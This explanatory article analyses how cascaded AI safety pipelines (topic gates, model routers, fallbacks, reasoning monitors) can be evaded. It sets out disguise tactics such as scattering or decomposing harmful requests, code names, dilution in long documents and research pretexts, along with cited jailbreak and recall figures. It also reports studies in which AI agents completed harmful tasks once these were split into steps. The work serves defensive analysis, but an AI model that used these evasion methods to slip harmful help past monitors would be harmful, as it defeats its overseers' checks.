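# Attacks on the routing step in AI safety pipelines

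## What is a conditional safety pipeline, and where does it branch?

A conditional safety pipeline is an AI system in which an early decision about a request determines how strictly the system checks it or which model handles it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all run such products. A program that is cheap to run sorts the incoming text, so a request for a birthday poem and a question about growing viruses can take different paths. Sorting saves money and spares ordinary users many needless refusals. It also gives attackers a new target, because a harmful request that the sorting step misjudges may never reach the system's strongest protection.

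Such a product is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers protect the model partly by training it to refuse requests such as help with a biological weapon. They also add classifiers, separate and usually smaller models that score text for some property. Some classifiers take only the user's request as input, and some only the answer. An exchange classifier takes the request and answer together, which makes coded language easier to catch. An activation probe is a very small classifier whose input is the protected model's internal activations, numbers the model already computes while it answers.

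### Why providers branch

The simplest design would run the best available classifier on every request and every answer. Anthropic tried something close to this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's earlier safeguard added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, and that both problems limited where Anthropic could deploy it. That refusal rate comes to 3,800 refusals per million requests, presumably most of them affecting harmless users. When the same team replaced the old pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, the safeguard became harder to fool but about 50% more expensive.

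To save money, a safety pipeline can use a gate, which is a cheap first classifier that decides whether a stronger, more expensive check runs. Engineers call the whole chain a cascade, and sending a flagged input to the stronger check is called escalation. If the gate costs c per request, the strong check costs C, and the gate escalates a fraction f of requests, the average cost per request is c + fC. This is cheaper than running the strong check on every request when c is less than (1 − f)C. For example, if the gate costs a tenth as much as the strong check and escalates one request in ten, the provider pays a fifth of what it would pay to run the strong check on everything.

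The cascade also helps reduce false refusals. When the gate flags a request, a second, more accurate stage checks it before the system decides whether to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the gate can therefore wrongly flag harmless requests far more often than would be acceptable in a classifier whose flags lead directly to refusals.

Some branches exist to save money rather than for safety. Companies that pay for every call to a language model want easy requests to go to cheaper models, and many will accept a somewhat lower success rate in return. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare tested automatic model choice on its own benchmark. It cost a third as much as using Claude Opus 5.5, a strong Anthropic model, and its success rate was ten points lower.

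### A score and a threshold

The simplest gate computes a number g(x) for an input x and flags the input if g(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold. Otherwise the input takes the lighter path. An operator can change τ much faster than they can retrain g, but changing it trades false positives against false negatives.

Take an invented batch of 1,000 requests, of which 20 should go to the stronger check and 980 need not. The same gate, at two settings of τ, might perform like this:

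| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the 20 that should be | 19 | 14 |
| Flagged, out of the 980 that need not be | 98 | 7 |
| All flagged requests | 117 | 21 |
| Recall | 19/20 = 95% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Precision | 19/117 ≈ 16% | 14/21 ≈ 67% |
| False positive rate | 98/980 = 10% | 7/980 ≈ 0.7% |

Recall is the share of inputs the gate should flag that it does flag. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that should have been flagged. The false positive rate is the share of the 980 other requests that the gate wrongly flags.

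At the low threshold, about five flags in six are mistakes. If every flag ended in a refusal, the provider would turn away 98 ordinary users to stop 19 dangerous requests, which would be acceptable for few products. The same threshold works quite well for escalation, because the strong check runs 117 times instead of 1,000 and only one harmful request goes unflagged. The high threshold has much higher precision but lets six harmful requests through.

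Precision also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If only 2 requests in 1,000 are harmful, the low threshold's precision drops to about 2%, even with the same recall and false positive rate. The most serious kinds of misuse are probably rarer than that. Developers who care mostly about recall therefore set τ low and accept many false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), for example, describes a "safety margin" of very likely harmless requests that the company's classifier flags out of caution.

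Whether a flag is correct depends on what the developer trained the gate to detect. A topic gate detects whether a request is about a subject such as biology, not whether it is harmful. A biology gate is therefore correct to flag a pupil's homework question about cell division, which the monitor behind it then has to clear. Such a gate can have excellent recall on text that is openly about biology and poor recall on text that hides its subject. The table's percentages are also averages over a batch of requests, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for wordings that score below τ.

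The input x is usually more than the latest message. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can set off a classifier. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* describes a router that chooses among language models for business customers, ranking them on the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. Anyone who can plant text in a web page or shared document therefore has some influence over g(x), even without an account on the service.

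### Three places for a branch

A pipeline can branch over which check runs, which model answers, or which parts of a model process each token.

Pipelines that branch over checks usually put a topic gate in front of a monitor that takes more compute to run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this setup for the model released in September 2026. A fast topical classifier scans all conversations and escalates anything related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity to a slower reasoning model, which can block the answer. OpenAI runs more than one topical classifier at this stage and escalates if any of them fires. This rule can only raise recall, but it also leads to more escalations.

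A pipeline that branches between language models uses a model router, a classifier that chooses which model answers each query. Most routers exist to save money. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-model version in the same form as the gate above. The router scores a query's complexity and sends it to the cheap model if the score is below τ and to the expensive one otherwise. The operator tunes τ on typical traffic so that only a chosen fraction of queries goes to the expensive model. Microsoft's product chooses among more than 40 models by estimating how well each would answer a prompt, then picking for quality, cost or a balance of the two.

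A safety fallback also switches models, but its purpose is to answer a flagged request with a less capable model instead of refusing it. Claude Fable 5 has unusually strong biological and hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, its flagged biology requests currently go to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, and its flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic argued that an answer from a good second-best model serves users far better than a refusal. A wrong flag then does less damage, so the gate can be very broad, sometimes absurdly so. In the launch week, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Not every flag leads to a fallback.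 On Opus 5, for example, Anthropic simply blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

The branch over parts of a model occurs inside a mixture-of-experts model, a language model in which a router selects a few sub-networks, called experts, anew for each token to process it. Shafran and colleagues group this design with model routers because it also selects a subset of components and merges their outputs. Expert routers are designed for efficiency, not as safety gates. They matter for safety only if a model's tendency to refuse depends on some experts more than on others.

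### Which path is the weak one

The weak path is the branch that gives a harmful request less checking, a model that refuses less, or a capability the system should have withheld. The weak path varies with the design, so an attacker may want to raise the score in one system and lower it in another.

| Design | What the score tracks | Weak path | Score the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic gate | Relation to a sensitive subject | The branch without the costly monitor | Below the threshold |
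| Cost router | Difficulty of the request | Whichever model refuses less | Depends on the models behind it |
| Safety fallback | Sensitive subject or apparent misuse | The most capable model | Below the threshold |

With a topic gate, the same model answers on both branches, and only the supervision differs. With a safety fallback, the term "weak path" can be confusing because that path leads to the strongest model. Someone who wants Fable 5's help with a dangerous virus gains little from an answer by Opus 5, so he wants the gate not to trigger and Fable 5 to reply.

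In a cost router, either branch may be the safer one. The router's scores track difficulty and price, and an operator who has never compared how often the available models refuse harmful requests may not know which is safer. Shafran and colleagues' attack pushes queries to the expensive model, because their attacker wants better answers than he paid for or wants to run up the victim's bill. An attacker seeking forbidden content might well want the cheap model.

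### Misrouting and jailbreaking

In an ordinary jailbreak, the attacker words a request so that the answering model complies despite being trained to refuse. An attack on the routing step instead targets the classifier, and it succeeds if the request changes path, whatever the model then writes. The natural measure of a jailbreak is how often it produces a harmful answer, while for a routing attack it is the rerouting success rate, the share of requests that the attack moves from their normal path to the one the attacker wants.

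Shafran and colleagues formalize this difference. For each query, they record which models a system calls and with what input. The operator sets a policy over those records, such as sending at most a fraction ε of queries to the expensive model. An attacker succeeds by making the system break its policy, regardless of what the answers contain. Their experiments also suggest that skill at jailbreaking does not necessarily carry over to attacking routers. Although instructions often sway language models, telling the system to treat a query as complex did not work well on the routers they tested.

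To get dangerous help from a well-built pipeline, an attacker often has to get past both the topic gate and the model's own refusals. If a biology request is worded so obliquely that the topic gate scores it low, it escapes the monitor, but the model may still recognise it and refuse. If a jailbreak gets the model to comply, the answer is full of biology, and a system that scans answers as well as requests has another chance to flag it. OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that browses the web and runs code for its user, scans both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) notes that an attacker would have to defeat the model's refusals and every layer of system protection as well. The wording must therefore look off-topic to a small classifier, stay intelligible to a large model, and draw out an answer that also looks off-topic. These requirements conflict, though experiments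 are needed to measure how much.

Misrouting alone is sometimes enough to get restricted help. OpenAI uses the GPT-6 Astra monitor to restrict some dual-use help, meaning help with both beneficial and harmful applications, that the model's own training doesn't lead it to refuse. One of OpenAI's examples is troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. If the model would answer such a request, the gate and the monitor are the only obstacles, and a request that gets past the gate avoids the monitor too. Fallbacks probably create many more such cases, because Anthropic diverts dual-use questions in whole fields such as virology and toxicology, and many of these are research questions that Fable 5 would have no reason to refuse.

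The seriousness of an attack also depends on whether it can be repeated. In its threat model for biology, OpenAI gives less weight to a single answer that slips past one layer, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need tailored troubleshooting over many steps. It is more concerned about a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. By the same reasoning, a disguise that keeps a whole project on the weak path is a much more serious routing failure than one that works once.

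### What the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the gate's design and parameters. He can compute g(x) on his own machine for as many wordings as he likes and search for one that crosses the threshold, without the provider seeing any of his attempts. This is realistic when the gate has been openly published or leaked.

An attacker who can see the gate's scores but not its internals can still search for an input that gets the score he wants, by submitting inputs and checking the score for each. This is slower than searching with access to the internals, and he may lose his account because each attempt leaves a trace. If the system returns only a verdict, flagged or not, he learns less from each attempt.

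An attacker with no access to the target practises on a surrogate, a similar classifier that he has trained or downloaded, and hopes that what fools the surrogate also fools the target. Shafran and colleagues call this case "black-box", but McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, call it "transfer" and reserve "black-box" for an attack run against the target pipeline itself.

*STACK* gives a rough idea of how much access to the target helps an attacker. It tested a pipeline with filters on both requests and answers, using ClearHarm, a set of requests for catastrophic misuse. The filters held existing attacks to a 0% success rate. A new attack that defeats the pipeline stage by stage succeeded 71% of the time in the black-box setting and 33% in the transfer setting, where the attacker had no access to the target. Losing access only roughly halved the attacker's success, so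 secrecy gives a defender limited protection. The filters ran on every request, with no lightweight gate in front, so the experiments did not test routing itself.

Real attackers and testers often have access somewhere between these levels. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-6 Astra "grey-box" access, with feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards, which is more than a customer gets. Ordinary users also get some information about routing. Anthropic's apps display a notice when a conversation falls back to another model, and each response from Microsoft's router identifies the model that wrote it. Users of these products never see g(x), but they can often work out which side of the threshold a request fell on.

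## How much protection depends on the routing decision?

If a gate fails to flag a harmful request, the strong check behind it never runs, so the pipeline's recall can't exceed the gate's, however good the strong check is. Measuring how much this matters in practice requires separate figures for each stage, which OpenAI published for ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

### The two tiers in ChatGPT agent

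OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as if it could. It ran a two-tier monitor on all of the product's traffic. The first tier is a fast topic gate that checks only whether content is related to biology. Flagged content goes to the second tier, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in writing before answering). This model compares the agent's answer with a taxonomy of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it.

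The taxonomy has three main categories. "Weaponization" covers help with almost no legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders. High-risk dual-use help would meaningfully advance work on designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent, even if the goal is a vaccine. Low-risk dual-use content is general scientific explanation that wouldn't directly enable laboratory work. Telling these categories apart is much harder than recognising biology, so OpenAI uses the slower model for it.

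OpenAI tested the two tiers separately:

| | Topic gate | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate biology from other content | Separate weaponization and risky dual-use help from other biology |
| Test set | Prompts and answers resembling real traffic | Hard cases, including jailbreaks that beat an earlier version |
| Labels | Synthetic | Assigned by biology experts |
| Recall | 0.960 | 0.838 |
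| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |

OpenAI chose a gate threshold that gave a recall of at least 0.95 on the traffic-like test set, accepting lower precision. The extra computation is modest. The gate escalates about 1.3 times as much content as there is biology content (recall divided by precision, or 0.960/0.737). If 3% of traffic concerned biology (an invented figure), the reasoning model would run on 3.9% of all traffic. Mistakes by the reasoning monitor affect users more, because its flags block answers. About a third of its flags on the hard cases were wrong.

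### Multiplying the recalls

Imagine 1,000 harmful biology requests. If the gate's recall is 0.960, it escalates 960 of them, and if the monitor's recall is 0.838, it flags about 804 of those. The recall of the whole pipeline is the product:

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80

Now suppose an attack lowers the gate's recall to 0.5 but doesn't change the monitor's performance. The gate escalates 500 requests and the monitor flags 419 of them, so overall recall falls to about 0.42.

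The attack also changes which stage most needs improvement. Without it, the monitor misses 156 requests and the gate only 40, so the monitor would be the sensible one to work on. Under attack, the gate misses 500 and the monitor 81, and even a perfect monitor would raise overall recall only from 0.42 to 0.50. An engineer couldn't detect the problem from the monitor's results alone, because the monitor would still flag 83.8% of the harmful content that reached it.

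This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. Strictly, the second factor should be the monitor's recall on harmful content that the gate has escalated, which is 0.838 only if the gate's verdict is unrelated to how hard an item is for the monitor. Without that assumption, overall recall can lie anywhere between r₁ + r₂ − 1 and the smaller of r₁ and r₂, where r₁ is the gate's recall and r₂ is the monitor's. For 0.960 and 0.838, the range is about 0.80 to 0.84. If the gate's recall falls to 0.5, the range widens to about 0.34 to 0.50, so dependence between the stages matters much more once someone has weakened the gate.

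A bigger problem is that the two recall figures come from different test sets. The gate's 0.960 is its recall on all biology content, most of it presumably harmless, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for harmful content. A request that openly names a pathogen may be easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about vitamins. The monitor's 0.838 comes from deliberately difficult examples, so the monitor would probably do better on typical ones. The combined figure of 0.80 may well be too low for undisguised requests. It illustrates how the stages combine but isn't an estimate of ChatGPT agent's actual recall.

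It also leaves out the model's own refusals. The model alone responded safely to 87.9% of prompts from red teamers (people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) who had doctorates relevant to biosafety. If its failures were independent of the monitor's, about 2.4% of such prompts would get an unsafe answer past both layers with the gate intact, and about 7.0% with the gate's recall at 0.5. Under the same assumption, the attack would triple the number of unsafe answers that get through, whatever the refusal rate.

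### Recall against someone who chooses the input

The measured recall of 0.960 can't rule out a drop to 0.5 on disguised requests, because it is an average over what ordinary users write. The gate missed 4% of the biology content in a sample resembling that traffic. If disguised requests made up less than 4% of the biology content, the gate could miss every one of them and still score 0.960. If a share w of the content is disguised, recall on that share could be as low as 1 − 0.04/w when w exceeds 0.04, and zero otherwise. Real attacks surely make up much less than 4% of the content. If one biology message in 10,000 were disguised, missing every disguised message would lower the measured recall by at most 0.0001.

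The labels add another uncertainty. OpenAI tested the gate against synthetic labels, which presumably means another model assigned them. If a harmful biology request were disguised well enough to fool both the gate and the labelling model, it would be labelled "non-biology", and the gate's failure to flag it would count as correct.

An attacker can also try again. With an overall recall of 0.80, the monitor misses roughly 20% of harmful requests. If an attacker tries five wordings, each with an independent 20% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance that at least one gets through is about 67%. This ignores the model's refusals and the risk that repeated attempts lead to a ban, since OpenAI also scans conversations for signs of biological misuse and closes accounts.

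Long projects favour the defender, at least if each request's chance of getting through is independent of the others. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers in a row and overall recall has fallen to 0.42. The chance that all ten requests get through is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a similar argument about hacking, where serious help takes dozens to hundreds of turns and the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each turn needs a separate jailbreak. But this calculation doesn't apply if one disguise works on every message. The attacker's chance of getting all ten answers may then be close to his chance of getting the first.

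### From face detection to spam filters

Cascades are much older than chatbots. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001), by Paul Viola and Michael Jones, describes a fast face detector that examined many small windows of an image. Each window went through a chain of classifiers, starting with very simple ones, and the detector discarded it as soon as any stage rejected it. Because almost no windows contain a face, the early stages could discard most of them with little computation.

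The recalls multiply here too. If each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces that reach it, the whole chain finds about 90% of them. Viola and Jones therefore tuned the early stages to reject very few faces, even though this let through many windows without faces. OpenAI's low threshold follows the same logic. Unlike attackers, though, the faces in a photo collection don't change in response to the detector.

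Spammers change their messages to get past filters. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an opponent who incurs a penalty for altering each message. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, measured the effect of a common trick, padding spam with words typical of legitimate email. Without any feedback from the filter, attackers could get half of the previously blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. When they could send test messages to the filter, 30 words were enough. Those filters mostly weighed individual words, so a modern topic gate should be harder to fool, but the result still suggests that it is reasonable to plan for recall to halve.

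### Both must flag, or either may flag

A cascade blocks an answer only if both stages flag it. A provider could instead run both classifiers on every answer and block any that either one flags. If the classifiers' errors were independent, recall would be 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). The table compares the two rules for a second classifier with a recall of 0.838, and adds a column for a cascade with a perfect second stage.

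| Recall of first classifier | Both must flag | Both must flag, perfect second stage | Either may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Under the "either" rule, an attack on the first classifier can't push recall below 0.838, the recall of the second classifier on its own. This holds even if the two classifiers aren't independent, as long as the attack doesn't affect the second classifier.

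The "either" rule produces more false positives. If the first classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless requests and the second 5%, again independently, the "both" rule blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and the "either" rule blocks 14.5%. The "either" rule is unsuitable for a topic gate, which is supposed to flag harmless biology, because the system would refuse to help with biology homework. The expensive model would also have to run on every request, which would eliminate the savings. The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic also uses the "both" rule.

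A provider can combine the rules by running several lightweight gates, escalating if any of them flags a request, and blocking only if the strong check agrees. Suppose an attack leaves two gates with a recall of 0.5 each. If their misses are independent, together they escalate 75% of harmful requests, and overall recall is about 0.63. If the same disguises work on both gates, the second adds nothing and overall recall stays at 0.42.

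### The monitors on OpenAI's 2026 models

OpenAI has kept the two-tier design and extended it to hacking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model, released in March, as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for a high level of hacking ability. A month later, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described a topic gate for cybersecurity in front of a "safety reasoner", a reasoning model that sorts answers into a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk answers. OpenAI gave no recall figure for this monitor.

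With GPT-5.6, in July 2026, OpenAI started running several gates for each conversation. The two stronger versions, Sol and Terra, have topic gates built on activation probes as well as an updated version of the older topic classifier. Luna, the cheapest version, has only the older kind. Sol and Terra also have another cascade, in which activation probes act as a gate while the model writes its answer. If a probe's reading suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue.

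For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the recall of the complete monitor instead of scoring each tier:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generated answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Overall if errors were independent (calculated) | 98.7% | 94.9% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but it probably means the share of cases that the monitor flagged at either point, since the figure is higher than both of the others and so can't be their average. If so, the monitor missed about four times as many cases as it would have if its errors on prompts and answers were independent. For cybersecurity, checking prompts added less than one percentage point to what checking answers caught. The errors may overlap because related classifiers and the same reasoner handle both kinds of text. Scanning a conversation at several points therefore gives much less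 extra protection than multiplying the miss rates suggests.

The combined figures also prevent the same calculation for ChatGPT agent. If the monitor as a whole flagged 94.8% of the biology cases, the gates must have escalated at least that many, but either tier could have missed the other 5.2%. The rise from 0.80 to 94.8% also doesn't show how much the design improved, because the test sets differ. The GPT-5.6 set mixes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators supplied, and synthetic examples of rarer behaviour.

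OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 against opponents who could adapt. The safeguards had an early recall of 93.5% on key prompts from red teamers attempting six new tasks related to future biological risks. OpenAI then ran the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks with blocking turned off, 10.0% with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI added further protections against that attack. Success on whole tasks is arguably more informative than recall on single messages, because one block may be enough to stop a long task.

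The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. Its testers could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and see the classifiers' labels live, which real attackers couldn't do. OpenAI worked to fix the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The published account doesn't separate attacks that avoided escalation to the reasoner from attacks that fooled it, so readers can't tell how often the routing decision was the weak point.

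OpenAI kept this monitor for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and gave the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. Its main new investment against misuse was in the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to beat earlier models, but half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce Astra's training data.

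The model can refuse a request whether or not the gate escalates it. If a disguise made the monitor useless without affecting refusals, and these test prompts were typical, 8.5% of the jailbreaks would succeed against Astra and 41% against GPT-5.6 Sol. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the layers are less likely to fail on the same inputs. Better refusals don't help with the dual-use assistance that OpenAI restricts only through the monitor.

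## How can a harmful request be made to look off-topic?

A topic gate can only score the text it receives, so an attacker has to make the request's subject hard to recognise from that text but still possible for the answering model to work out. The attacker can split the request up, replace the words that reveal its subject, place it inside a longer text, or present it as ordinary research. These tactics are known, and *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which catalogues jailbreak tactics from real use, lists coded language, softened wording and requests folded into another task. Ciphers and rarely used languages can also hide a subject, but they mostly exploit gaps in the gate's training.

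### Splitting the request

Attackers can split either the wording or the task. To split the wording, they scatter a harmful question through harmless material, such as computer code, in a single message and have the model put it back together. Cunningham and colleagues call this a reconstruction attack. No stretch of the text contains the phrases that would reveal the subject to the gate. Those phrases often become detectable once the model starts to answer, because it tends to reassemble the question first.

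In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into several questions that are harmless individually, then combines the answers. This hides the connection between the questions from the gate. The connection may never appear in any text the provider checks, because the attacker can combine the answers on his own computer.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful computer tasks, such as stealing data or falsifying audit logs, and had a language model divide each one into about six steps. They then gave the steps one at a time to three guard models (openly available safety classifiers), which labelled about 97% of them harmless. These labels were mostly reasonable, since the steps were meant to be harmless in isolation and a human check of a sample mostly confirmed the labels.

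The same researchers gave the tasks to seven AI agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and cleared the conversation after each step, as if each step came from a new account. When given whole tasks, six of the agents refused 88% to 96% of them. When the tasks were split into steps, those six refused a step in 6% to 17% of the tasks. The share of tasks they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%, and most of the remaining failures came from clumsy execution.

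Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compared how well a classifier detects split questions and ordinary jailbreaks. The harmful and harmless prompts in their test came from questions on the same sensitive subjects, so the subject alone couldn't separate them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one 71% of the time for jailbreaks and 60% for split questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the classifier on examples of the same attacks raised the figures to 89% and 76%.

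A user's history can restore some of the lost connection. When Brown and colleagues gave a larger model up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's past, its score rose from 71% to 86%, although an attacker could still raise false positives by mixing in many innocent questions. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues that history is essential because innocent users send the same requests as attackers, and no classifier can distinguish them using only the current request. But an attacker can spread questions over accounts that the provider can't link. If innocent requests arrive from similar-looking new accounts, stopping more attacks requires blocking more innocent users.

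When the model works as an agent, its actions may let a monitor catch the attack earlier. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that agents working through a divided task typically take smaller harmful actions, such as accessing credentials, several steps before the one that completes the attack. The benchmark credits a monitor only for flags within a "harm window", so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything at the start.

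### Metaphors and code names

An attacker can also keep the request whole and change its vocabulary. In Anthropic's tests, some attackers got the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and others used riddles and metaphors. This hides from the gate the technical terms that mark a text as chemistry or biology. The model can still interpret the request because the conversation contains either the code or enough clues to work it out. This disguise probably works best when the gate is much weaker than the model it protects, because a small gate may be unable to solve a riddle that a large model solves easily.

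The answer alone may look like a recipe, so the meaning may become visible only to an exchange classifier.

With image generators, a request's harmful meaning may appear only in the picture. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found that two text classifiers for sexual content represented metaphorical prompts internally in ways that didn't closely match the patterns associated with sensitive material. The same prompt produced an explicit picture with some random seeds (the starting numbers for image generation) and an innocent one with others. A classifier that takes only the prompt can't predict which picture will appear, so a reliable check has to examine the picture.

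### Burying the request in a long task

An attacker can put one harmful question in a long document that is otherwise harmless. The gate receives the whole document, but the words that reveal the harmful request make up a tiny share of it and may barely affect the score.

*LongGuard* (2026) measured this dilution in guard models. The models' recall on unsafe content fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000 tokens when benign text filled the extra space. When repeated copies of the unsafe passage filled it instead, recall at 32,000 tokens was about 42 percentage points higher, so most of the loss came from dilution and a smaller part from length itself.

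A harmful question buried in harmless text should be easier to detect in the answer if the answer is mostly about that question. If the model also completes the harmless part of the task, that material dilutes the answer too. In the *LongGuard* tests, recall on answers fell from 83.5% when at least half the text was unsafe to 33.6% when less than 0.5% was. Recall on prompts fell similarly.

Very small classifiers can be unstable even when the added text introduces no new subject. *Overflip* (2026) tested nine guard models with 22 million to 596 million parameters, small enough to serve as gates that use little compute. Five of them changed at least one verdict from malicious to benign when the researchers lengthened the input by repetition. One model, Llama Prompt Guard 2, had correctly flagged 92 malicious prompts. Repetition reversed 71 of those verdicts, and padding reversed all 92. These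 models detect jailbreaks and planted instructions, not topics, so the exact figures may not apply to a topic gate.

### Passing harmful work off as research

Some dangerous biology requests need no strange wording, because legitimate research can also involve pathogens and toxins. To make a live vaccine, scientists grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to protect against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. According to the company, sophisticated attackers know how to exploit this overlap to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

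A topic gate should still flag the request, because it is openly about biology. But the monitor behind the gate lacks evidence of intent. Often that evidence isn't in the text and appears only when the provider learns who is asking or when someone uses the answer to do harm.

This helps explain why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. If every biology question goes to a weaker model, an attacker gains nothing from an innocent pretext. But the policy also shut out doctors, students and biologists. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The narrower classifier has to distinguish harmless biology from dual-use biology, though, so an attacker now has a reason to disguise dual-use work as a textbook question.

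Classifiers and models may also judge danger by the wrong features. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on routine biology tasks and tasks with hidden threats, found that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the underlying biology. An agent might refuse a harmless task that contains alarming keywords and miss a hazard inside a protein structure file. A topic gate would probably classify such a file as biology, but the next check would need to determine what the protein does.

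### Topic gates and harm classifiers miss different things

A harm classifier detects whether content is dangerous, whatever its subject. A disguise can therefore fool one kind of classifier and not the other. The entries below are inferences from what each kind detects, not measured results.

| Disguise | Topic gate for biology | Harm classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wording scattered through one message | Probably misses it | Probably misses it until the answer begins |
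| Task divided into harmless questions | Flags any question that is openly about biology | Passes each question, correctly |
| Metaphors or code names | Probably misses them | May flag the evasive style |
| Harmful question in a long document | May miss it through dilution | May miss it through dilution |
| Harmful work presented as research | Flags it | May accept the pretext |

In a cascade, metaphors therefore mainly threaten the topic gate, while research pretexts and divided tasks mainly threaten the monitor. Improving the gate's recall on biology would do little against pretexts or divided tasks. The gate Cunningham and colleagues built is trained to detect jailbreak attempts rather than topics. It might flag a suspicious riddle even if it can't decipher the chemistry, but it is presumably less likely than a topic gate to escalate a calm, professional question about viruses.

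Harm classifiers also perform very differently on different subjects. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them on safe and unsafe texts about the same topics, which a pure topic gate would score about equally. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 had a recall of 76% on cybersecurity but only 3% on material based on the EU's data protection law. Granite Guardian 3B, a small IBM model, was much steadier, with recall between 55% and 90%. The classifiers generally missed unsafe content more often than they flagged safe content. The benchmark has no separate biology domain, but its results suggest that a provider should test its harm monitor on each subject that the gate escalates.

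### Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers

Anthropic's older safeguard used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Both ran on all traffic, so attackers had no routing step to evade. They could scatter the parts of a harmful question so that the input classifier missed it, then tell the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier missed that too. The output classifier never received the request, so if the request defined a code, the classifier might not be able to interpret an answer that used it.

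Cunningham and colleagues paid outside red teamers to look for universal jailbreaks, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 across their testing campaigns. Each attack had to work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

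Red teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or about one per 53,000. Four of the 13 got the model to answer all eight questions. The red teamers estimated that these four took an average of 27 hours to find, which is less than four working days for someone with the right skills. The query count may make the system look safer than the hours do, because once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it.

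### What a disguise costs the attacker

A model that has to decode a question and disguise its answer may do worse at the question itself. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using two disguises that split the question into fragments and obscured the answer. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under the first disguise and 49% under the second. Guessing would give about 25%, since the questions have four options, so the model kept only about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first disguise and almost half under the second.

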